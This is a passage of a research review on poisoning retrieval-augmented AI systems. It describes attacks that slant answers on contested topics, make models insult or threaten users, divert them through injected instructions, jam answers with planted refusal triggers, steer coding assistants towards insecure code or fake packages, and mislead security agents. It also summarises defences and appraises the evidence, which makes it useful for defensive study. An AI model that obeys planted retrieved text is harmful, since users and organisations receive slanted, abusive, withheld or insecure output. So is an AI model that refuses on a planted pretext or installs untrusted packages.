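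For each of 452 contested questions, Wu and Saxena planted one, five or ten passages in a knowledge base of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. One passage displaced 15% of the relevant genuine passages that the undefended retriever had previously placed in the top five, and ten displaced 98%. Answers shifted in the attacker's direction, and shifted further with more planted passages. The shifts, which the study presents as graphs, were similar for Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. They were smaller on two other datasets with narrower questions. Wu and Saxena prompted the models to think critically, but also to reach their own conclusions instead of summarising the passages, which probably discouraged two-sided answers.

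Yang and colleagues measured how the slant grows with the amount of planted material. Their attacker also only adds documents. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 210 questions on 42 topics, gave it five passages for each question, and had a separate model label the answers +1 for supporting, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposing. The stance score is the average of these labels, so a score of +0.373 means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 in every 100 answers.

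| Planted share of the ProCon documents on a topic | Documents planted to support | Documents planted to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Without planted documents, the score was +0.043. At the highest share, the model received an average of 1.7 planted passages out of five in the supporting direction and 1.4 in the opposing direction. An attacker can therefore slant the answers without crowding out opposing views, which makes this result more worrying than the larger shifts from FlippedRAG.

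Four other recent models moved the same way at the 18.9% share. Planted supporting documents produced scores between +0.318 (Gemma 4 31B) and +0.495 (Llama 4 Maverick), while planted opposing documents produced scores between −0.314 and −0.424 for three of the models but only −0.095 for Gemma. The models had instructions to answer directly in three to five sentences, using only the retrieved documents. A system that allowed longer answers might have presented more of both sides.

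### Slanting the questions around a topic

Companies that worry about slant tend to protect the sensitive question. DiscourseFlip avoids this protection by influencing answers to related questions instead. For example, an attacker who wanted to persuade people that AI shares are in a bubble would target questions about Microsoft's stock or the dot-com crash. Each answer can look reasonable on its own, but together they push readers towards the same view.

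The attacker can plant ten documents per topic but can't see the retriever or the model. Gong and colleagues tested the attack on 40 topics and 5,843 questions, with a knowledge base of 679,402 chunks collected through web searches. They scored stance from 0 to 2, as in FlippedRAG, and measured the share of answers that moved towards the attacker's side. With Llama 3.1 8B and the most vulnerable retriever, 27% of answers moved when the attacker was promoting support for the topic and 33% when the attacker was promoting opposition. With a Qwen retriever, the figures were 12% and 14%.

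Ordinary variation probably accounts for several percentage points of each figure. With the Qwen retriever, 4.5% of answers moved towards the target, even though PoisonedRAG's documents reached the model for only 0.8% of questions.

Gong and colleagues then instructed the system to stay neutral on the central topic. DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its reach, because many of the affected questions didn't count as about that topic. An organisation that tests only questions plainly about the topic would miss much of the slant.

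The set-up favoured the attacker, though. The prompt instructed the model to treat retrieved text as absolute truth, even where it contradicted the model's existing knowledge. Both models were "abliterated" versions, modified to stop them refusing requests. The attack's writing step also turned mild claims into absolute ones, so the planted text was often closer to exaggeration than to selected fact. The results are good evidence that slant can spread across related questions, but they don't reliably show how far it would spread in a company's assistant.

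Confundo can produce slanted answers too, and slant for commercial gain also appears outside the laboratory, in attempts to influence what public assistants recommend.

### Bias against social groups

*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that stereotype people by characteristics such as gender. One example comes from BBQ, a standard set of questions for detecting social bias. A boy and a girl stay behind to talk to the teacher after their first maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The story gives no evidence either way. When a planted document adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, the model answers "the girl".

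Unlike a policy debate, this question has a correct answer, which is that nobody can tell. An organisation can therefore test for such bias with ordinary accuracy checks, provided it includes questions where the right response is that the information is missing. It can also compare outcomes between groups. Wang and colleagues define group fairness as a limit on how much an outcome measure may differ between any two groups.

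The attack by Wang and colleagues adds a feedback loop. After each biased answer, the attacker analyses how the model expressed the bias, writes new documents that reinforce it and puts them in the knowledge base, so later answers draw on more biased material. The researchers report that the whole attack significantly increased bias in several mainstream models.

The attacker in this study adds documents and also alters the vector space in which the retriever compares texts, so that the planted documents rank higher. That takes unusual access, which an insider or an intruder might have but someone who only publishes web pages wouldn't. The feedback loop is easier to imagine in an ordinary company. If the retailer's staff save the assistant's answers to the shared drive that it searches, they put slanted answers back into the knowledge base, and deleting the original poisoned document wouldn't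 remove them.

### Effects on readers

Chen and colleagues tested FlippedRAG on 54 people, 27 in each of two groups. The control group used a question-answering service before the researchers poisoned it, and the other group used it afterwards. Participants did not know the purpose of the experiment and could not talk to each other. Everyone then rated three proposals from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

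| Topic | Attacker's aim | Control group | Exposed group | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | support | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 (0.04 to 1.30) |
| Corporate income tax | oppose | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 (−1.56 to −0.22) |
| Medical aid in dying | oppose | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 (−3.00 to −1.08) |

All three differences are statistically significant and in the attacker's direction. They average 1.2 points, a fifth of the scale's range, which Chen and colleagues report as a "20% shift". On medical aid in dying, the control group leaned towards support, while the exposed group was clearly opposed.

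But the researchers asked for opinions only after people had used the service, and they don't mention assigning participants to groups at random. So some of the gap may have existed beforehand, especially on medical aid in dying, where opinions within each group varied most. The intervals are also wide, so the true size of each effect is very uncertain.

The DiscourseFlip experiment fixed both weaknesses. Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 81 college students to three groups, and the published percentages are consistent with 27 students in each. One group used a clean system and another used a poisoned one, with four rounds of questions and answers on each of two topics, Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Both groups rated their opinions before and after.

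Opinions in the clean group stayed largely stable. In the poisoned group, 52% of students moved towards the attacker's side. The average shift was 22.6% of the scale for Biden and 23.7% for James, or about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. It is unclear whether these averages cover the whole group or only the students who moved. If they cover only those students, the average for the whole group would be nearer half as large, depending on how the other students' opinions changed.

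The remaining group used the poisoned system but had a different task, judging whether someone had manipulated the answers. These students didn't report their own opinions.

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, and named the real target | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulated, but named another target | 52% | 41% |
| Normal answers | 26% | 52% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack was largely imperceptible, because on average 85% of students either saw nothing wrong or named the wrong target. But by the same figures, 74% of students suspected manipulation in the Biden answers and 48% did in the James answers, though most of them couldn't tell what it was for.

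Neither reading settles how well people detect slant. The researchers had told these students to look for manipulation, which would make anyone more suspicious. No group looked for manipulation in clean answers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If 70% of students would also have suspected the clean Biden answers, the 74% would be almost no evidence that students can detect slant. Ordinary users, who have no reason to look, would probably notice less.

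Both experiments measured opinions around a short, concentrated session, and neither reports a later follow-up. The shifts may fade within days, and people who see slanted answers only occasionally may change their opinions much less. Multiplying the students' 1.4-point shift by the number of people who use an assistant could therefore greatly overstate the effect.

Even a brief effect can matter if it comes just before a decision. The retailer's manager may know little about payment providers and may choose one that afternoon, so an effect that fades within a week would be enough to win the contract. Neither experiment measured such decisions.

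### Balancing the evidence

If the harm comes from the mix of passages, a system can control the mix without identifying which passages an attacker planted. Yang and colleagues built a filter that does this between the retriever and the language model. A small classifier labels the 20 best matches as supporting, opposing or neutral. The filter then passes on the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a category runs short, the filter searches down to the fiftieth match. Yang and colleagues also added an instruction telling the model that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

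At the highest share of planted documents, the two parts contributed very different amounts:

| Defence | Documents planted to support | Documents planted to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balancing only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balancing and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The full method also brought the scores closer to zero at the lower shares, though at 6.4% the improvement could be due to chance. With the four other models, a small slant of +0.045 to +0.063 remained when the planted documents were supportive.

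After balancing, about one in five of the passages the model received was still planted. When the attacker's aim was opposition, a filter that chose passages for their varied content let through slightly fewer planted passages than balancing did (0.90 against 0.99), yet the answers were more slanted (−0.148 against +0.038). Passages with different words and arguments can still all favour the same side.

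The method adds a modest amount of computing time and makes no extra calls to the language model. Classifying 20 passages took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to generate an answer, or 954 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about 16%. When there was no attack, automatic ratings of how well answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while ratings for accuracy and source support barely changed.

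Mistakes by the classifier are a more serious problem. For 23% to 30% of questions, it mislabelled at least one of the five passages it selected. In one question about electronic voting machines, planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mistook the hostile tone for opposition to the machines and filled both places for opposing passages with planted documents, so the number of planted passages in the prompt rose from three to four. An attacker who knew about the filter could write documents this way on purpose.

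Wu and Saxena's BiasDef instead tries to remove the planted passages, which tend to be unusually relevant and one-sided. It tests every possible relevance cut-off and picks the one where the distributions of polarization scores above and below it differ most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then discards every passage above that cut-off. In theory, this separates planted passages from genuine ones perfectly if every planted passage is more relevant than every genuine one.

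In tests with the DeepSeek model, BiasDef reduced the slant to about a sixth of what it was without the defense and added 465 milliseconds per question. It also discards some of the best matches when nobody is attacking, which lowered the share of relevant passages it found from 0.64 to 0.56. An attacker can evade it by planting milder passages, but those slant the answer less.

The tests of balancing used only contested questions, so they could not reveal a further problem with fixed quotas. On a question with strong evidence on one side, such as the safety of the HPV vaccine, two places for each side would make a settled matter look evenly disputed. An attacker who wanted to create doubt would need only two opposing documents, because the filter would reserve places for them. Other questions, such as the retailer's choice among several payment providers, don't divide into support and opposition.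 Before adopting balancing, an organisation has to decide which questions have two sides that deserve equal space, because Yang and colleagues' classifier can't identify those questions.

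## Laboratory tests of harmful and withheld answers

Besides causing false or slanted answers, a poisoned document can make an assistant insult the user, print something unrelated or refuse to answer. Researchers first measured these harms in 2024. They have since repeated the refusal tests on much newer models, but the figures for abusive answers still come from small models of that period.

### Abuse set off by one word

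The attacks on factual answers each targeted a particular question. In *trigger-based* poisoning, as *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines it, the attacker instead picks a set of questions, such as all those containing a certain word, and the poisoned document affects only those questions.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built an early example. Their attacker plants one document and picks a word that people use naturally, such as a brand name. The document must rank high for questions containing the word and low for all others. If *s*(*q*) is the similarity score a passage needs to reach the top *k* for question *q*, the document's vector *d* must satisfy

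sim(*d*, *q*) > *s*(*q*) when *q* contains the word, and sim(*d*, *q*) < *s*(*q*) when it doesn't.

This is possible only if the word changes a question's vector enough. Of 198 words the researchers tried, roughly half worked.

The main tests used the MS MARCO dataset, five retrieved passages and open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each trigger word, the researchers took 25 real questions and ran the test three times. When the trigger was "BMW", Vicuna 7B insulted the user in 52% of cases, and Llama 3 8B made death threats in 28%. Some of the abusive answers also addressed the question about the car.

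Planted instructions alone produced no insults or threats, because the models' safety training prevented them. To overcome it, Chaudhari and colleagues added text computed from the model's internal parameters, which requires a model whose parameters are public or stolen. Milder hostile statements were easier to produce. The attack made four models say they hated Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox in 80% to 96% of cases, and two of the four did so with a planted instruction alone.

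The attack's success also depends on the retriever. Documents built for the retriever Contriever reached the top five results only 16% of the time with a retrained version of it, and never with two other retrievers. But the researchers got a document retrieved by NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, a commercial product whose retriever they didn't know. They tested that product for slanted opinions and the disclosure of private passages, but not for abuse.

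### Diverting the model from the question

*HijackRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests a form of indirect prompt injection in which the retrieved text contains instructions to ignore the user's question and do something else. The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and the system passed five passages to the model. The black-box attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time with Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and ChatGLM3 6B.

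The study names Contriever as its default retriever, but its headline results match those for a version tuned on MS MARCO. With ordinary Contriever and Llama 3, the success rate was 73–85%. When the system retrieved ten passages instead of five, so that at least half were genuine, the headline range fell to 69–88%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if one fixed, harmless phrase appeared in the answer. They list spam and requests for users' personal details as other possible aims, but didn't measure them. Their results are good evidence that retrieved text could take control of these models, but do little to show that the models would have produced abuse. In the Phantom tests, models that readily followed an instruction to refuse did not produce threats without a further attack on their safety training.

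Neither study tested dangerous advice, such as a harmful dose of a medicine. Other researchers have used poisoned retrieval to make a model give help it would normally refuse. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for these systems, builds on evidence that retrieval can make a model's output less safe even when the documents are clean. An operator who finds a harmful answer therefore has to check the retrieved documents before blaming an attacker.

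### Blocking an answer

Making a model refuse is easier than making it threaten someone, because developers train models to refuse when they lack information or when answering seems risky. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) described a "jamming" attack, in which the attacker adds one document, a "blocker", that makes the system decline a particular question.

The attacker can edit the blocker and question the system, but doesn't know which retriever or model the system uses. A program edits the blocker by trial and error, keeping changes that bring the system's answer closer to a refusal. The refusal may cite a lack of information, a risk of harm or a risk of spreading falsehoods. Normally four of the five passages in the prompt are still genuine, so the blocker has to cause a refusal even when the prompt contains evidence that answers the question.

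Shafran and colleagues tested 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, counting a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. The attack jammed 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the dataset, the retriever, the type of refusal and which of six open models the system used. The system never retrieved a blocker document for a question other than its target. Planted instructions to refuse worked less consistently, with success rates from under 10% to 90%.

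The attack had serious weaknesses. A blocker built for one model jammed at most 19% of questions on another open model, and at most 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a test with ten questions, blockers built directly against commercial models jammed three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rewording the question cut success on the open models to 2–16%. Most blockers also contained unnatural text that a simple filter could detect.

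A model can score well on a standard safety benchmark and still be vulnerable to jamming. Of three models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 was the easiest to jam, even though the DecodingTrust benchmark rated it the most trustworthy. Three models are too few to establish that safer models are easier to jam. But many safety tests count a refusal as a success, so they can't detect attacks meant to cause refusals.

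### Refusals in newer models

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) introduced MutedRAG, a simpler attack that uses planted instructions to trigger a model's safety rules. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested MutedRAG and the jamming attack on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also tested WDoS, which disguises an instruction to refuse as a safety warning, and versions of PoisonedRAG and AuthChain adapted to cause refusals.

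The TabooRAG attack plants a document that contains no instructions. The document makes a harmless subject look restricted or dangerous, so the model declines to answer. The attacker prepares the document on a separate system and never has to query the target. The original jamming attack needed about 3,900 model calls per question, which an operator might notice.

The table shows the range of success across Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, with 200 questions sampled from each. The last column shows the results with an added filter that screens new documents for planted instructions.

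| Attack | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 30–64% | 20–25% | 5–7% |
| MutedRAG | 68–75% | 2–6% | 0–3% |
| WDoS | 21–95% | 9–88% | 0–1% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted (five documents) | 38–50% | 29–43% | 15–29% |
| AuthChain, adapted | 37–71% | 26–59% | 22–55% |
| TabooRAG | 53–62% | 69–95% | 68–76% |

MutedRAG almost stopped working on GPT-5.2, and jamming became much weaker. TabooRAG worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the older, smaller Llama. Once the system had retrieved the TabooRAG document, GPT-5.2 refused about 93% to 97% of the time, so most of the failed attacks failed because the system had not retrieved the document.

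Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse similar categories of risk, so a document that triggers a refusal in one model tends to do so in others. The results fit that explanation, but newer models aren't uniformly more vulnerable. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was 60% to 64%. GPT-5.2 also wrote the planted documents and judged the answers, which may have raised the success rate against it. When five weaker models wrote the documents from scratch, the success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions was 42% to 66%, compared with 76% when GPT-5.2 wrote them. All the tests ran offline on public datasets.

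### Answers with no content

An attacker can make an answer useless without causing a refusal. When asked about refunds, the retailer's assistant might reply that refund periods vary, sources conflict and several factors matter. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this a "soft failure" in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. They planted one document per question and had a language model score each answer's usefulness.

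With Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, 80% to 98% of answers became vague in this way, while fewer than 15% became outright refusals. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA (a personal finance collection), and the researchers used only those that the clean system had answered properly. Standard safety classifiers detected almost no refusals, so an operator using one to monitor refusals would miss the attack.

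These models are old, and the study's tests on commercial ones were small. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues expect users to blame gaps in the documents rather than an attacker. That seems likely, but they didn't test this with users.

### Why a refusal looks normal

Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is harder to recognise as an attack than a false answer is, because models often decline questions anyway and a refusal contains no claim to check. Results from several of the studies support this. In the Phantom tests, for example, models often declined questions before anyone had planted a document. The figures below are averages over questions containing "iPhone", "Netflix" or "Spotify".

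| Model | Refusals without attack | Refusals with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51% | 91% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21% | 95% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 83% |

Gemma 7B refused 77% of these questions under attack, but that figure overstates the attack's effect because the model refused more than half of the questions without it. Under the same attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51–68% of questions and GPT-4 refused 11–25%. Chaudhari and colleagues give no rate without the attack for those two models, so its effect on them is unknown.

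Newer models also often decline to answer. Li and colleagues excluded questions that a model had failed to answer before the attack. Their percentages for GPT-5.2 fit samples of 108, 153 and 65 questions out of 200, which would mean the clean system left between 24% and 68% unanswered, depending on the dataset. When Shafran and colleagues slightly reworded questions to an unpoisoned system, 5% to 14% went from answered to unanswered.

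Suppose the retailer's assistant normally declines 10% of its 5,000 questions a month, including 10% of the 200 about refunds. An attack that blocks half of the refund answers the assistant would otherwise have given adds 90 refusals. The overall refusal rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation. The rate for refund questions rises from 10% to 55%, so the attack would be obvious to anyone who tracked refusals by subject.

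Asking a model to check whether a refusal is justified may not help. When Li and colleagues tried this, the TabooRAG attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell by less than three percentage points on every dataset, because the planted document gave the model a plausible reason to refuse.

### Costs to the organisation

None of these experiments measured complaints, legal claims or lost working time. A customer who receives a death threat from a company's assistant would probably complain, and might publish a screenshot or sue. Staff would also notice quickly and could switch the assistant off.

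Withheld answers usually do less harm per case but can continue for longer. If each of the retailer's 90 blocked questions takes ten minutes to look up by hand, the attack wastes 15 hours of staff time a month. The harm is much greater when the user needs the answer urgently, or takes "I don't have enough information" to mean there is nothing to find.

Shafran and colleagues describe several people who might want an answer withheld. A business owner could keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, an employee could hide customer complaints from a manager, and a company could conceal facts from a legal or regulatory review. They also note that questions to retrieval systems are often predictable, for example when people use a system to fill in standard questionnaires, so an attacker could know the exact wording in advance. These scenarios are hypothetical. The experiments used general-knowledge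 questions from public datasets, and nobody was relying on the answers.

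## Tests of coding assistants that retrieve insecure examples

Retrieval-augmented code generation is RAG applied to programming. When a developer asks for a function, the assistant retrieves code snippets, documentation and patches, and the language model often follows these examples closely when it writes the code. If an example contains a security flaw, the model may copy the flaw, and the developer may ship it in a product. Deleting the poisoned example from the knowledge base would not then remove the flaw from the product.

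### Poisoning with real vulnerable code

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python. Each function had one version with a real security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. They built the clean knowledge base from the fixed versions and poisoned it with the flawed ones. As the developer's request, they used a description of what each function does, written by a language model if the original code had none. Four models then wrote code for these requests, with one retrieved example in the prompt.

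In one scenario, the attacker knows the request in advance, perhaps from a public list of planned features, and plants the flawed function that matches it best. The table shows the share of generated code that was vulnerable. JINA is a dense retriever, while BM25 matches words.

| Model | JINA, clean | JINA, one poisoned example | BM25, clean | BM25, one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
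| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| Code Llama 13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

The study's best-known result is that about 48% of Code Llama's output was vulnerable with one poisoned example per request, up from 29% without poisoning. Planting nine examples per request raised the figure only to 53%.

BM25 retrieved the poisoned example for only 5% of requests, compared with 38% for JINA, but it also ranked the right function first for only 14% of requests, compared with 79% for JINA. An organisation that switched to BM25 for safety would lose most of the benefit of retrieval.

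In the other scenario, the attacker doesn't know the requests and plants flawed versions of common kinds of function. When the attacker added about 2,400 examples, equal to a fifth of the knowledge base, 36% of Code Llama's output was vulnerable with JINA, up 7 points, and 35% with BM25, up 8 points. (The study's text gives 37% for JINA, but its table gives 36%.) The attacker needed about 9,600 examples for poisoned code to reach JINA's prompts nearly as often as it did with one well-aimed example. A company that publishes its development plans may therefore make poisoning much easier.

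### What counted as vulnerable

Lin and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, as the judge. It compared the flawed and fixed versions of a function, described the flaw and its correction, and then looked for the same flaw in the generated code. Two of the researchers checked 360 of GPT-4o's answers by hand and found that the judge was 72% to 84% accurate, depending on the programming language.

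In a separate test on the original functions, the judge's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 12% to 19% of the fixed versions. False alarms could therefore account for much of the code rated vulnerable without poisoning. The increases under poisoning are more reliable than the rates themselves, since the judge makes mistakes in both conditions. But the increases are also biased, because when the system had retrieved a poisoned example, the judge also checked for that example's flaw, which gave it an extra chance to flag the code.

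Poisoned examples alone can't explain some of the increases with BM25. With nine planted examples per request, BM25 put a poisoned one in the prompt for 7% of requests, yet the share of Llama 3's output that was vulnerable rose by 11 points. Differences of a few points in this study may therefore be noise, but the increases of 16 to 19 points with JINA are probably too large to be noise.

Lin and colleagues found that functional quality hardly changed. They measured it by comparing the text of the generated code with the fixed version, without running the code. In the scenario with known requests, the score never moved by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A flawed function may differ from its fixed version by only a line or two, which would barely affect this score. Still, the flawed functions came from real projects, where they presumably worked well enough before somebody found the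 flaw, so they would probably pass ordinary quality tests too.

### Examples made for the attack

An existing flawed function may not suit a developer's task. In *CodePoisonRAG* (September 2026), Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko wrote and tested 85 insecure examples, each matched to one expected task. Each example contained a weakness the attacker had chosen and comments that falsely described the code as safe. The examples covered ten kinds of weakness in Java and C. The attacker knew nothing about the victim's retriever, model or defences.

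The researchers added the examples to a knowledge base of 12,053 fixed functions. The examples then made up 0.7% of the knowledge base. For each request, the system passed three examples to the model, always including the matching poisoned one. An attack counted as successful if a judge model, GLM-5.1, found the chosen weakness in the generated code. The last column shows the results with CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

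| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

When Gadey and colleagues replaced the poisoned examples with safe ones, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29%), so the attack raised that model's rate by 64 percentage points. They report no such baseline for the other two models.

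The false comments mattered little, since the attack on Code Llama succeeded 77 times without them. Rewording the requests made almost no difference either, and the attack succeeded 78 times. The researchers also tried 50 requests that the attacker had not anticipated. The system retrieved poisoned examples for eight of them, and six of those eight answers were vulnerable.

The choice of judge had a large effect. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same Qwen answers, it found the weakness in all 85 instead of 68. With CodeGuarder, it did so in 61% of answers instead of 40%. All three code-writing models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not apply to larger commercial models.

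Gadey and colleagues report that their attack beat the 2025 one by 97% to 67% on four kinds of weakness, but those figures aren't comparable. The 67% covers only requests for which the system had retrieved a vulnerable example, and the two studies used different requests and judges. Purpose-made examples may well be more effective, but nobody has tested both kinds under the same conditions.

### From a poisoned snippet to a deployed flaw

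A developer at the retailer might ask for a page where support staff can download log files by name, a task similar to one Gadey and colleagues used. The poisoned example leaves out the safe example's check that the requested file is inside the log folder. Without that check, a user may be able to request other files on the server, such as one containing passwords. Code Llama reproduced this kind of weakness in all ten tasks that tested it, and Qwen in seven.

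The developer tries the new page, downloads a log and sees that it works. An automated test that requests a known log and checks its contents would also pass. A security test that requests a file outside the folder and checks that the request is refused would expose the flaw. But somebody has to think of writing that test, and an assistant that has copied the flawed example may not suggest it.

A code reviewer could also catch the flaw by checking whether the code limits which file names a user can enter. Missing code is harder to notice than incorrect code, and a hurried reviewer may believe the false safety comment if the assistant has copied it too. Neither study measured how often reviewers would notice the flaw.

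Static analysis, in which software examines code without running it, is well suited to finding this flaw. Some tools trace what a user types through the program and warn if it reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, without being checked. Lin and colleagues decided against such tools because their models wrote isolated functions that were hard to compile. The tools should work better on the retailer's function, which would be part of a complete program.

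If the flaw gets through all of these checks, the retailer can still limit the damage by restricting which files the web server may read. The retailer could also record which examples the assistant retrieved for each piece of code, then use that record to find other code based on the poisoned example once someone discovered it.

### Malicious packages

Generated code with no flaws of its own can still do harm if it uses a malicious package. Packages are ready-made software that developers download from public registries, and on many registries anyone can publish one. Installing a package can run its code immediately, with the developer's access to passwords and files.

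In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted documentation to steer assistants towards fake packages, and counted the attack as successful when the generated code imported one. For matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 3% to 27% with five other models. Success ranged from 29% to 96% for one package in the Rust language, and never exceeded 16% in JavaScript. Some of these rates are based on very few requests, and those for seaborn, another charting library, are consistent with a sample of 15.

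Misspelled package names often failed because the models corrected them. But a fake package with "malware" in its name still appeared in 20% to 53% of answers, depending on the model. These tests favored the attacker, because poisoned documents often took more than half of the ten places in the prompt.

Ye and colleagues also ran three common code checkers, Bandit, Pylint and Flake8, on code that DeepSeek-V3 had written from clean documents and from poisoned ones, and found no significant difference. These tools look for insecure or badly written code and don't check who published an imported package, so they would be unlikely to catch the attack. But the comparison was a weak test, because DeepSeek-V3 had used the fake package in only 2% to 27% of its answers for the libraries concerned.

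The ImportSnare attack relies on a developer installing the recommended package. Many coding agents now install packages themselves, so nobody may check the package name first. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested nine combinations of agent and model on projects with altered setup instructions. The agents read these instructions in the project's files rather than retrieving them from a knowledge base. The agents caught obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs, but most combinations installed packages from untrusted sources, and all nine installed package versions with known security flaws every time.

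Detection also depended on the coding tool used with the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted source in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a different untrusted source in all ten runs with Copilot CLI, but in none with Claude Code. A company therefore has to test the particular combination of model and tool it uses.

A field experiment reported in August 2026 shows that AI agents inside companies install unknown packages. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers searched 6,214 company domains for documentation written for AI agents. On 120 sites, the documentation named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. A machine at a Fortune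 500 company responded within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, according to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security site. The unregistered names were mistakes rather than poisoning, but an attacker could have registered them.

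In 2025, Ye and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used retrieved documentation in this way. In October 2026, the company Forever Security revealed a related attempt, in which an instruction file in a Downloads folder was meant to make Codex install a malicious package (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026).

Checking packages before installation addresses this problem more directly than examining the generated code does. Bagmar and Saraf found that an automatic check of each package's name, source and version closed most of the gap. A company can go further and allow only approved packages, although Ye and colleagues warn that this could make developers depend even more on a few popular libraries.

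## Tests of security tools that retrieve false security knowledge

Security teams use retrieval-augmented tools to study newly discovered flaws, classify network traffic and look up suspicious web addresses. These tools retrieve write-ups of past attacks, labelled traffic records and reports about criminal groups, much of which come from the public internet, where attackers can also publish. A coding assistant that retrieves an insecure example may add a flaw to a product, whereas a misled security tool may overlook an attack under way or block a legitimate customer.

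Researchers have tested whether false security knowledge reaches the model and whether it changes the model's conclusions. None of them connected a poisoned tool to a live network, so the tests give little direct evidence about the damage a wrong conclusion could cause.

### False write-ups about software flaws

After a software flaw becomes public, people publish write-ups explaining how to exploit it. An AI security agent can retrieve these write-ups and use them to check whether an organisation's own systems are vulnerable. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) built such an agent with a knowledge base of 8,651 write-ups and planted false ones among them. Each false write-up presented a false claim as security knowledge and contained no instructions to the model. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to produce.

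The agent first worked on 11 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a deliberately flawed program. The challenges came from Dreamhack, a training site, and are mostly discussed in Korean, so there were few English write-ups besides the planted ones. Park and colleagues counted a poison as adopted if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the poisoned write-up.

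In the simplest test, the researchers gave the model the poisoned write-up and the challenge's files. When no other source competed with it, Claude adopted the write-up's false information in all five challenges reported, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine. The poison led the agent to dismiss the real flaw in four of the nine challenges, to pursue a route that didn't exist in three, and to attempt the right kind of attack with faulty reasoning in two.

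These perfect scores come from selected cases. Park and colleagues also describe challenges in which the agent rejected the poisoned information, and others in which Claude Opus 4 accepted it but the newer Opus 4.6 did not.

The researchers then let the agent search the knowledge base itself and use its normal tools. In the successful attacks, the poisoned write-up ranked at or near the top of the search results. But the researchers had removed correct write-ups where necessary so that they wouldn't compete with the poisoned one. The test shows what can happen when an attacker controls the only relevant source, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would gain that control.

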